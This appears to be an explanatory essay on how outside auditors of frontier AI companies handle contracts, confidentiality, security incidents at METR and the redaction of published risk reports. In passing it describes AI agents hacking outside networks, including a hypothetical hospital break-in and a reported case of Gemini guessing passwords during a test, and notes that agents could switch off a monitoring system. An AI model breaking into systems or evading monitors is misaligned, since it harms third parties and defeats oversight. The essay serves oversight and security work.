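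Companies might also reply that they would share less without control over publication. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify a veto over everything. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public facts and used it heavily, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. So at least one company has given an outside evaluator very deep access without keeping a veto over those conclusions.

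An auditor and a company could make a suppressed report easier to notice by announcing each audit when it begins, with its subject and planned publication date. If the model is still secret at that point, they could announce the audit when the model launches.

### METR's terms, payment and AEF-1

One of METR's published principles for working with AI companies shaped its November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Disclosing this reveals none of the company's secrets and lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. If a contract makes its own terms confidential, the auditor might not be able to give readers even this information.

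METR's terms with companies vary. In its 2026 pilot, the four participating companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI could redact non-public information for that investigation. This power was narrower than the one OpenAI had held over conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. METR may have gained bargaining power as its reputation grew, in which case a new auditor should not expect the same terms.

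METR also refuses payment from AI companies, and it did the Hugging Face investigation unpaid. It is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made by or at the direction of staff at frontier AI companies. METR says independent funding has been crucial to its choice of research. Refusing payment should also help in negotiations, because a company has a weaker claim to own work it hasn't paid for.

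METR's refusal of compensation doesn't cover the free model time it gets from the companies. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and counts model credits as one form of it. By that definition METR receives compensation, and a company could withdraw it after an unfavorable report. OpenAI says payment never depends on an assessment's results, which addresses the crudest kind of pressure but doesn't guarantee an assessor a second contract. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A contract could support that independence by guaranteeing model access until the auditor has published and answered any challenges.

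Smaller auditors may get more help from a shared standard than from METR's example. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work, AEF-1. The standard covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

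Each of those subjects depends on clauses like the ones in OpenAI's excerpts. For instance, a company's veto over publication weakens independence, and secret contract terms weaken transparency. If one auditor refuses a veto and another accepts it, the company can hire the second. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. AEF-1 could serve that purpose if enough evaluators insist on it, but companies don't have to agree. An auditor that relies on the standard should also get permission to say publicly which parts of it the engagement met.

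### Breach and disclosures required by law

OpenAI's excerpts contain no clause on what happens after a breach. Under ordinary contract law, a company could sue for its losses or ask a court to stop further disclosure. If the information is a trade secret and the misuse was wilful and malicious, US federal law also allows a court to award additional damages of up to twice the original award. The company's quickest sanction is to end the auditor's access, which it can do without going to court.

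A company gains little from making an auditor's liability unlimited, because a nonprofit with a budget in the millions couldn't repay the loss of a secret worth $1 billion. But the threat will make the auditor's staff leave out of their reports anything that might be confidential, including facts that the contract allows them to publish. Capping liability at the level of the auditor's insurance would give the company about as much money in practice and cause less self-censorship. The contract should also require the auditor to report an accidental leak at once, and treat a promptly reported leak more leniently than a concealed one.

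The third excerpt permits disclosures "required by law or court order". The auditor must make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This arrangement is common but can be expensive for a small organisation, which might ask the company to pay its legal costs.

The exception covers only disclosures that the law requires. Byrne's letters were requests, so an auditor under OpenAI's terms could not have handed over a full report because a committee chair asked for it. The exception might cover a response to a formal order. It does not cover an auditor that voluntarily warns a regulator, however serious the danger.

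### When the auditor finds a serious danger

Suppose an auditor reads the transcripts of an unreleased model and finds that the company's AI agents have broken into a hospital's network. The hospital doesn't know. The auditor tells the company, which says it is still investigating. Under OpenAI's excerpts, the transcripts are outputs of a non-public model, so the auditor can't warn the hospital without written permission. The excerpts have no exception for whistleblowing or for danger to the public.

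Several laws override private contracts to some extent, but they mostly protect employees or reports of illegal conduct.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Difficulty for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A suspected violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer | It bars claims under trade secret law and doesn't expressly bar a claim for breach of contract |
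| US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | A possible violation of securities law, to the Commission | A danger may involve no such violation |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the state's attorney general and certain others | The auditor's staff work for someone else |
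| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of a breach through work, including staff of contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed areas; the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act | The danger must involve a breach of those laws |

The California law is the most similar to the hospital case in subject, because it covers danger as well as illegality. It also forbids contracts that would prevent a covered employee from reporting such a danger. But it protects employees, and giving an auditor employee-like access doesn't make the auditor an employee. The law could therefore protect a safety engineer at the company who reported a catastrophic danger, but not an auditor who read the same transcript and made the same report.

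In the hospital case, the US trade secrets law would probably help the most. A break-in may well be a crime, so an individual auditor could report it in confidence to a government official without liability under trade secret law. The law wouldn't cover a call to the hospital, and it wouldn't clearly apply if the auditor had found a dangerous but lawful flaw, such as a monitoring system that agents could easily switch off. A court might refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a contract that required the auditor to keep a grave danger secret, but an auditor can't count on that when it has to decide within a day.

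Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith safety research and auditing if the auditor follows established best practices. Until such laws exist, the contract has to provide that protection. A workable clause would narrowly define when the auditor may disclose information outside the company, for example when there is a credible risk of death, serious injury or major damage that the company has not contained. The auditor would first tell a named senior person at the company, then its board. If the company did not act within an agreed time, perhaps 24 hours during an attack, the auditor could give the authorities and any victims the facts they needed to protect themselves.

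The company will worry about false alarms, with some justification. An auditor may misread a test as a real attack, and criminals can learn from a public warning how to exploit a security flaw. The clause could therefore require a second qualified person at the auditor to confirm the danger, and exclude training methods and working attack instructions from any warning. It shouldn't let the company decide whether the trigger has occurred, because the clause exists for cases when the company is wrong or slow. If a company won't accept any version of the clause, the auditor learns this before seeing any confidential documents and can still decline the audit.

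## How auditors guard what they are told, and how that has failed

A contract gives a company a remedy after a leak, but preventing one depends mostly on the auditor's habits and computer security. In the leak model, which uses invented figures, a possible break-in at the auditor added about five times as much risk as the eight people working there. METR has described its precautions publicly, along with two incidents in 2026 that some of them failed to prevent.

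### METR's procedure

In February 2026, METR described how it protects unreleased models and companies' private information. The system mainly targets leaks in conversation and through computers, though it also limits what a disloyal employee could take. For a new model, it works roughly like this:

1. METR checks the background and references of the people it hires. New staff get one-to-one confidentiality training, in which they practise answering sensitive questions in realistic settings.

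2. Staff assign each piece of information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within METR. The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels and documents, so nobody has to remember it. The levels also cover METR's funding, its policy work and its relationships with companies.

3. Staff use the model's animal codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and by default they call the developer the "playful-panda" lab, or whatever the animal is.

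4. The researchers on that evaluation, who alone can query the model, work in secret copies of METR's agent and analysis code, which the rest of the staff can't open.

5. METR controls channel membership centrally, and staff can't share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing.

6. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews them afterwards, and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

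The need for secret copies of code is easy to overlook. An engineer who adapts shared code to a new model may add a setting that no public model needs, and colleagues who read the change will learn something about the model. Using codenames in private conversation mostly builds a habit, since someone who says "playful-panda" at a desk is less likely to name the company in a café. METR hasn't published the number of slips in its log, so outsiders can't tell how often the procedure fails.

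### How careful people give things away

METR's policy also warns that secrets can be revealed by accident. Screens outside meeting rooms often display the names of bookings, so any passing visitor could learn from a calendar entry called "playful-panda call with Google" which company the codename refers to. People can also overhear confidential conversations if a room is poorly soundproofed.

Denials are harder to handle. Suppose a reporter asks whether METR has access to unreleased models from each of four companies. If an employee truthfully says "no" about three of them and "I can't comment" about the fourth, the reporter can infer that METR has access to the fourth company's models. Staff therefore have to respond the same way whether or not METR has access, even when "no" would be true and seem harmless. METR gives them standard responses to sensitive questions.

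Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are another risk. A researcher who knows a launch date and bets on it may move the price, and anyone who recognises the account can infer that the researcher knows something. If the researcher has forecast every previous launch, stopping can reveal just as much. It is safest never to forecast on subjects the job might touch.

METR also asks staff not to say, outside official communication, that no company has a model anywhere near able to do a certain task. When someone who tests unreleased models says this, they reveal something about those models too. Staff may still make specific comparisons based on public information, such as METR's published results for two models. But the rule stops some of the best-informed people from correcting an exaggerated rumour.

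### The technical controls

METR's staff can sign in only with FIDO2, a standard that replaces passwords and text-message codes with a cryptographic key that a fake website can't capture. Most services also reject any device that METR hasn't approved. Researchers reach models through METR's private network, where an internal proxy checks permission for every request.

METR's computers run only approved programs, and certain sensitive files open only on authorised devices. Logs from most platforms go to a central system that checks for hijacked accounts and unauthorised access to data, and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. Outside specialists advise METR on security, and METR has its systems tested at least once a year.

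With these controls, a stolen password alone should be of little use to an intruder. But they protect METR's own computers and platforms, and in March 2026 a researcher put a METR key outside those systems.

### The stolen key

On 31 August 2026, METR published an account of that incident and of a separate attack in May. METR sorts its data and model access credentials into four categories.

| Category | Data | Credentials | Exposure in 2026 |
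|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts already public | None | Nothing secret to expose |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models | An attacker stole a key in March; a bug made data reachable in May |
| Sensitive model access | Results and transcripts from private models, or with hidden chains of thought | Keys to unreleased models, hidden chains of thought or models without the usual safeguards | The same bug made some misfiled transcripts reachable in May |
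| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None | None known |

The researcher involved in the March incident had no access to the two most sensitive categories. They were running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, and had deliberately put it on the public internet behind a Google login. An AI had written the app from plain-language instructions, and a fault in the app silently switched off the login. For several days, anyone who found the server could use it.

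METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names suggesting language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the server for its API key and got it. The key lets software use a model on METR's account. The attacker also installed a login key to get back in later.

Over three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. METR gives several reasons why its staff didn't notice. Its own evaluations use enormous amounts of model time, and tests of unreleased models produce so many strange errors that staff had stopped finding them alarming. An internal dashboard didn't show every user the requests that the provider was rejecting for exceeding its limits. The credits were free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time METR had no way to set a limit on that kind of key.

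METR also received no bill that might have exposed the theft. Part of the fix is up to AI companies, because an auditor can't cap spending on an API key unless the provider allows it.

One safeguard did work. METR had given the researcher a key only to public models, so the attacker got free use of models that anyone could pay for. If the server had held a key to an unreleased model, the attacker could have used that model for three weeks.

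When staff realised that the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation, they traced it to the server, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the AI company concerned. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and searched separately for further damage. Neither the staff nor Calif found any loss beyond the one key.

### The misfiled transcripts

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other sites, scanned METR's new services and sent its staff phishing messages.

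Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The queries returned only public data by default, but a bug could also give access to unpublished data. The database should have contained nothing more sensitive than results from public models, but it also held some transcripts that belonged in the sensitive category.

METR hasn't explained how they got there, but the mistake may have happened because the same model can produce both generic and sensitive data. METR treats a transcript from a public model as generic unless it includes the hidden chain of thought or comes from a version with the safeguards disabled, which makes it sensitive. A program that files transcripts by the model's name alone would put some of them in the wrong place.

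An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had sent some requests to the service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached private data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find and exploit the bug, then identify and download the right records without causing any error messages.

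After the tip, METR shut down nearly all of its public services, including the vulnerable one, and blocked its own staff from sensitive data. A few days later it switched the vulnerable service back on without noticing the bug, but the attackers didn't try it again.

In March, a limit on access protected the sensitive material. In May, the corresponding limit had already failed for the misfiled transcripts, which stayed private because the attackers apparently missed the bug. As far as METR knows, neither incident exposed the most sensitive category, which includes training methods and release dates.

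METR's belief that nobody took sensitive information is plausible, but it depends on METR's own records. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its records of the May attack may be less complete than those it would have of a similar attack now. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* retells that account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

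Most of METR's changes address a specific cause. It tightened its rules on putting METR keys or data on outside machines, and researchers now need a security review before they put an app on the public internet. It added spending alerts where possible and reduced false alarms. Public services now run in a separate environment, so a mistake in one shouldn't expose internal data. METR also hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer.

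The separate environment makes misfiling less dangerous, but METR hasn't described a check that would find misfiled records. It can probably afford one, since two weeks before it disclosed the incidents, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A smaller auditor would struggle to pay for the same changes.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

METR had a security credential, SOC 2 Type 1, before either incident. A SOC 2 report gives an outside audit firm's opinion on an organisation's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. METR calls its credential a certification, but AuditBoard's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that, strictly speaking, nobody can be certified under SOC 2. A company should therefore ask for the report and read it.

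METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* includes an opinion signed on 16 December 2025 by the audit firm Insight Assurance, which concluded that METR had accurately described its evaluation platform and that the platform's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. The controls include background checks, encryption, quarterly access reviews, and a yearly test of the incident response plan. The opinion is useful evidence that METR had a serious security programme.

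The opinion, however, is that the controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively", which a Type 2 examination tests but a Type 1 doesn't. According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, a Type 1 auditor looks at a single instance of a control, while a Type 2 auditor picks random instances from across a period. If staff skip a required check one time in ten, looking at a single instance has a 10% chance of revealing it, and looking at 25 random instances has a 93% chance.

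METR's March incident illustrates the difference. The controls in the report include a monitoring tool that raises alerts when usage passes set thresholds. Nobody had examined whether, in operation, busy staff would recognise a real problem among hundreds of false alerts.

The report covers only one platform and excludes developers' test environments, so it did not cover a researcher's personal server. The platform included a web viewer, but that may not be the public viewer involved in May. The report also excludes Amazon's controls over the servers that METR rents.

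SOC 2 has separate criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and METR's report covers only security. Many security controls also help keep secrets, but a company about to share training methods should ask why the report leaves out confidentiality.

Some details in the report would be worth negotiating. METR allowed up to three days to remove a departing employee's access, which is long enough to copy many files, and gave new staff 30 days to complete security training. A company could insist that the auditor close accounts on the day their owners leave, and that staff finish the training before they see the company's information.

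The quality of the audit firm matters too. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, fabricated SOC 2 evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this, saying it supplied standard templates and independent auditors are responsible for their opinions. METR's report lists Vanta, not Delve, as its compliance platform. But the concern extends beyond Delve, and Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urges company boards to question cheap SOC reports.

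### What other auditors publish

Apollo Research publishes less about its technical security than METR does. In an early policy, it declined to discuss those practices in public. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists broad measures such as strong authentication, role-based access and logging. Under those norms, partners can request details, so Apollo's public reticence isn't a sign of weak security. In November 2025, Apollo was still working towards a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard.

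Two of Apollo's published ideas go further than METR's. The early policy suggests software that hides the identity of the model and its developer even from the researcher running the test, who sees only "model 1". The researcher may still recognise the model from its style, and may test it less well without knowing what it is. Apollo also treats every new project as secret until someone makes the case for opening it up. A similar default for data would protect an unlabelled transcript but not a mislabelled one.

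SecureBio tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. In its published practices, which build on the evaluators' standard AEF-1, it mainly describes how it protects its tests from AI companies, and explains little about how it stores what they tell it. It keeps some questions entirely private, withholds the answers to others, and gives the companies only summary scores so that they can't train a model on particular tasks.

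An auditor's test systems can also fail by letting a model out. Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 during a test that Irregular ran, in one case by guessing passwords. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Keeping models in, like keeping intruders out, depends on how well the auditor separates its test systems from the internet. METR says an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its own evaluations.

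Ranking auditors by the number of incidents they have disclosed would be a mistake. METR would look worse than an auditor that has disclosed none, but that auditor may have had no incidents, missed them or kept them private.

### What a company can check before it shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argued in 2025 that assessors should show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Hurel and colleagues would make a security assessment mandatory before access is given. Neither sets a pass mark, so each company must decide what to accept. The check should be proportionate to the sensitivity of what is shared. A company sharing only an incident that most of its engineers know about doesn't need to spend weeks reviewing an auditor's security.

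A company can start by tracing an imaginary document through the auditor's systems. The auditor should be able to name the device on which it arrives, the people who can open it, the backups that will contain it and the date staff will delete the last copy. The company should also ask which AI tools may read it. METR's 2025 report lists OpenAI among the software METR uses, and a competitor of OpenAI would want to know whether its documents could reach OpenAI.

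Next, the company can test a few controls with harmless material. It could send the auditor a dummy file and ask a week later for a list of everyone who has opened it. It could also ask the auditor to close a test account and see how long that takes. To look for the kind of mistake METR made in May, the auditor could search its least protected database for transcripts from restricted models, hidden chains of thought and versions without safeguards. It can report only the number of matches, so that the company doesn't see other clients' data.

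The company should also examine the access it provides. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer, including hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically. An auditor's key should work only for the agreed models and dates, and should have a spending limit even if the credits are free. The company can also watch for unusual use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* that an AI provider raised the alarm when an intruder, who obtained 29 keys, used an inactive account to break into Comet, which makes a tool for testing AI applications.

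Finally, the company should ask about past incidents and what changed afterwards. A good answer connects each cause to a fix and admits what the auditor still doesn't know. Warning signs include:

- The auditor can't find out within a day who has access to a client's files.
- Staff share logins, or use keys that never expire.
- Researchers can put client data or keys on their own machines without asking anyone.
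- The auditor mentions a SOC 2 report but won't show it, or the report covers a system that won't hold the company's information.
- The auditor claims never to have had a slip, and keeps no log in which one would appear.

If an auditor's employee tries to impress a company in a meeting by sharing an unpublished detail about a rival, the company should expect its own secrets to come up when the auditor next meets that rival.

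## Redacting a report for the public

A published report can reveal confidential information that the auditor has protected, so someone has to decide which passages to remove. Often both the company's report on its own models and the auditor's review of that report need checking. An auditor who has read the company's unredacted report can tell the public whether the company removed too much, which other outsiders can't judge.

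### The steps

1. The company writes the full version first, as if only cleared people would read it. Authors who write for the public from the start leave sensitive facts out as they go, and the auditor then has no full text to compare with the public one.

2. Staff mark each passage that has to go, give a reason for it, and draft any replacement text. The reason should be specific enough to dispute. An auditor can check whether a passage "would help someone avoid our monitoring", but can't do much with "sensitive".

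3. The auditor compares the two versions using software that lists every difference, so that it also catches changes outside the marked passages. It may ask for a smaller cut or for a summary of what is missing.

4. The company publishes the report with each gap visible and labelled with its reason. It should delete the words from the file, because a black box drawn over text in a PDF can leave the words underneath for anyone to copy.

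5. The auditor states publicly whether the missing passages affected its conclusions, and which ones did.

If the company keeps editing the report after the comparison, the auditor will have vouched for a different version from the one the public reads. METR's 28 October review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report covered the version that Anthropic had shared two days earlier.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

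That review is the best-documented example of an auditor judging a company's redactions. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft with the proposed redactions and replacement text. It asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate, without revealing what they hid. Anthropic also asked METR to use four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
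- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small in scope. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how they differ between generations, along with the status of some internal research. The public report marked every redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this so that readers could be fairly sure that Anthropic hadn't altered the rest of the text.

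Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fell under one or the other. A year later, Anthropic gave much the same reasons for not publishing all of its safety information, citing compute and training as examples of commercial secrets.

METR also thought the balance was reasonable. It had the impression that publishing each passage would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

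METR asked for a change only on the materiality criterion. Anthropic had removed its reasons for ruling out dramatic differences in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR needed this information to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's argument also covered Opus 4.1, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise what was missing.

The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" behind Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR agreed that the estimate and the details should stay secret, and found that they were the only redacted information material to its assessment.

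Readers therefore know which claims depend on hidden evidence and roughly what the evidence is. They still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

The materiality criterion is worded too narrowly for other auditors to copy. It covers only redactions that bear on the auditor's disagreements, but readers have more reason to worry about hidden evidence that led the auditor to agree. METR addressed that kind of evidence anyway, because the redacted information was part of why it accepted that the report's conclusion applied to Opus 4.1.

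#### Four ways to handle one sentence

A company can often publish part of a sensitive fact. Suppose the full version of a report contains the sentence "Effective compute grew 3.2 times, so we do not expect a dramatic jump in capability" (the figure is made up for this example).

| What the public version contains | What a reader learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence and no gap | Nothing, not even that something is missing | Nothing |
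| A marked gap, labelled "commercially sensitive" | That the company withheld a fact, and why | Almost nothing |
| "We estimated the growth in effective compute and gave the auditor the figure" | What kind of evidence exists and who has seen it | That the company measures this |
| "Effective compute grew less than tenfold" | Enough to judge whether the conclusion follows | An upper limit |

METR's recommendation led Anthropic to publish something like the third version. The fourth is better for readers if the argument holds for any growth below the limit. A company that finds even the limit too revealing can still publish the third version.

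#### Disagreements over labels

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, used the same criteria. This time there were five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

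These are small corrections, but the reason on the label is often the only information a reader has for judging the redaction. A reader who sees "operational security" rather than "public safety" is likely to think the company is protecting itself as well as everyone else.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR didn't identify the passage, so readers couldn't press Anthropic about it.

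### When the auditor's own report has gaps

A company may also remove material from the auditor's report. The auditor can't then judge the redactions neutrally, but it can tell readers about them. After METR published its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the omissions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had taken out details and specific wording from its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August.

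Sato wrote that none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as robust formal oversight. His list is useful, but anyone who read the report and not the forum would have missed it. Anthropic used footnotes to tell readers about each gap at the point where it mattered.

Sato's assurance is also incomplete. Longer extracts from a model's reasoning let readers decide for themselves whether METR interpreted the model correctly. Removing them can make METR's conclusion harder to check even when it doesn't change the conclusion. An auditor should therefore tell readers both whether the missing evidence affected its conclusions and whether the published evidence is enough to support them.

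In METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed, but said its descriptions covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

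The published evidence supports a wide range of conclusions. The main finding in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main analysis of benchmark scores put the speedup at 1.9 times. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the benchmark analysis could reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

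If redactions matter less, a sentence or two may be enough. At the top of its report on four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states both that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it and that it redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made only minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions.

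Redaction statements are harder to write when a company can edit the auditor's words. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but edits don't show in the final text the way redactions do, so readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any. METR could solve this by also publishing its draft, with any confidential facts removed.

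### Leaving a fact out of the first draft

A report can have no redactions and still leave out much of the evidence it relies on. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered a section with no redactions. But Anthropic's argument in that section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey published only in summary. METR had seen some of this evidence, partly through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Judged by the number of redactions, this section would seem more open than the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which had five.

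The survey shows how much a summary can leave out. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR had the survey questions, in which the most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero.

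Five participants had at first given a different answer, as Anthropic disclosed in another document, and Anthropic followed up with all five. METR learned from correspondence that one of them never directly answered the question, so a missing answer had been counted as a "no". A review of redactions wouldn't have caught any of this, because nobody had removed anything.

When a company removes a passage from a report, an auditor can compare the public version with the full text, and the company has to give a reason for the removal. If the author never wrote the passage, there is usually nothing to compare or explain, and no record that anyone decided to leave it out. Strict rules on redaction could therefore make things worse, because a company that expects an auditor to count and criticise its redactions can avoid the criticism by writing a vaguer report.

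This needn't involve bad faith. Every report leaves out most of what its authors know, and an auditor can't review every omission, but it can keep track of the omitted facts that changed its mind. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR labelled some of its objections as resolved by private correspondence and noted others that it had made less severe because of it. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR learned privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR published that number and explained that it wasn't very worried because Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of the environments the scan missed.

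An auditor can do this more systematically by asking the company to list the evidence for each main claim and mark each item as published, redacted or never included in the report. The auditor could then describe the last group to the public in general terms, much as METR's table did for its own report in November.

#### Rewording

Companies can also change what a passage means without leaving a gap. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above two was plausible.

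The public wording accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An auditor who checked only the marked redactions would have missed this omission.

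#### Corrections made during a review

The public can also miss problems that a company fixes before publication. An earlier draft of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, after Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points. METR published these counts but not the earlier draft, so readers can't see everything that Anthropic originally got wrong.

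METR published two reviews of the February 2026 report. One covered Anthropic's text as METR had received it, and the other accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the original review. Publishing both reviews lets a company correct a mistake while keeping a public record of it.

### What the law requires

California has put some of these practices into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish documents including a transparency report for each new model and, for large developers, a safety framework. Section 22757.12(f) of the state's Business and Professions Code sets the rules for redacting these documents.

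A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules correspond to two of METR's criteria, scope and justification. The statute doesn't require the developer to weigh its interests against the public's, or to disclose whether the redacted passages matter to its conclusions. It also doesn't require an outsider to compare the redacted and unredacted versions. The developer decides what is "necessary", though the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document.

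SB 53 is stricter than METR was in that it does not list "commercially sensitive" as a permitted reason for redaction. Much commercially sensitive information is also a trade secret, but some of it is merely awkward for the company. If a document required by SB 53 contained a passage like the one in which METR found no intellectual property, the developer could cut it only by showing that it was a trade secret or that another listed reason applied.

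The redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act, so they don't cover an auditor's own review. They also do little about omissions. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far they involved third-party evaluators, but a developer can write a short summary instead of redacting a long one, and then it has no redaction to describe. The main limit on this is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith.

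New York's RAISE Act, as the state's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have let the attorney general see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The original bill separated what the public may read from what an official may, and the British committee that asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's report wanted the same distinction.

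### Would a dependent auditor approve too much?

An auditor who needs a company's cooperation has a reason to approve its redactions. An objection will annoy the company, and the public can't see the hidden text, so it won't notice if the auditor stays silent. Anthropic supplied the criteria for METR's review, and METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods at the time would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

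The auditor may also benefit from the secrecy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. This would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. By the same argument, a redaction that protects the company's secrets can also protect a careless auditor from criticism, so neither party negotiating the redactions necessarily wants the public to see more.

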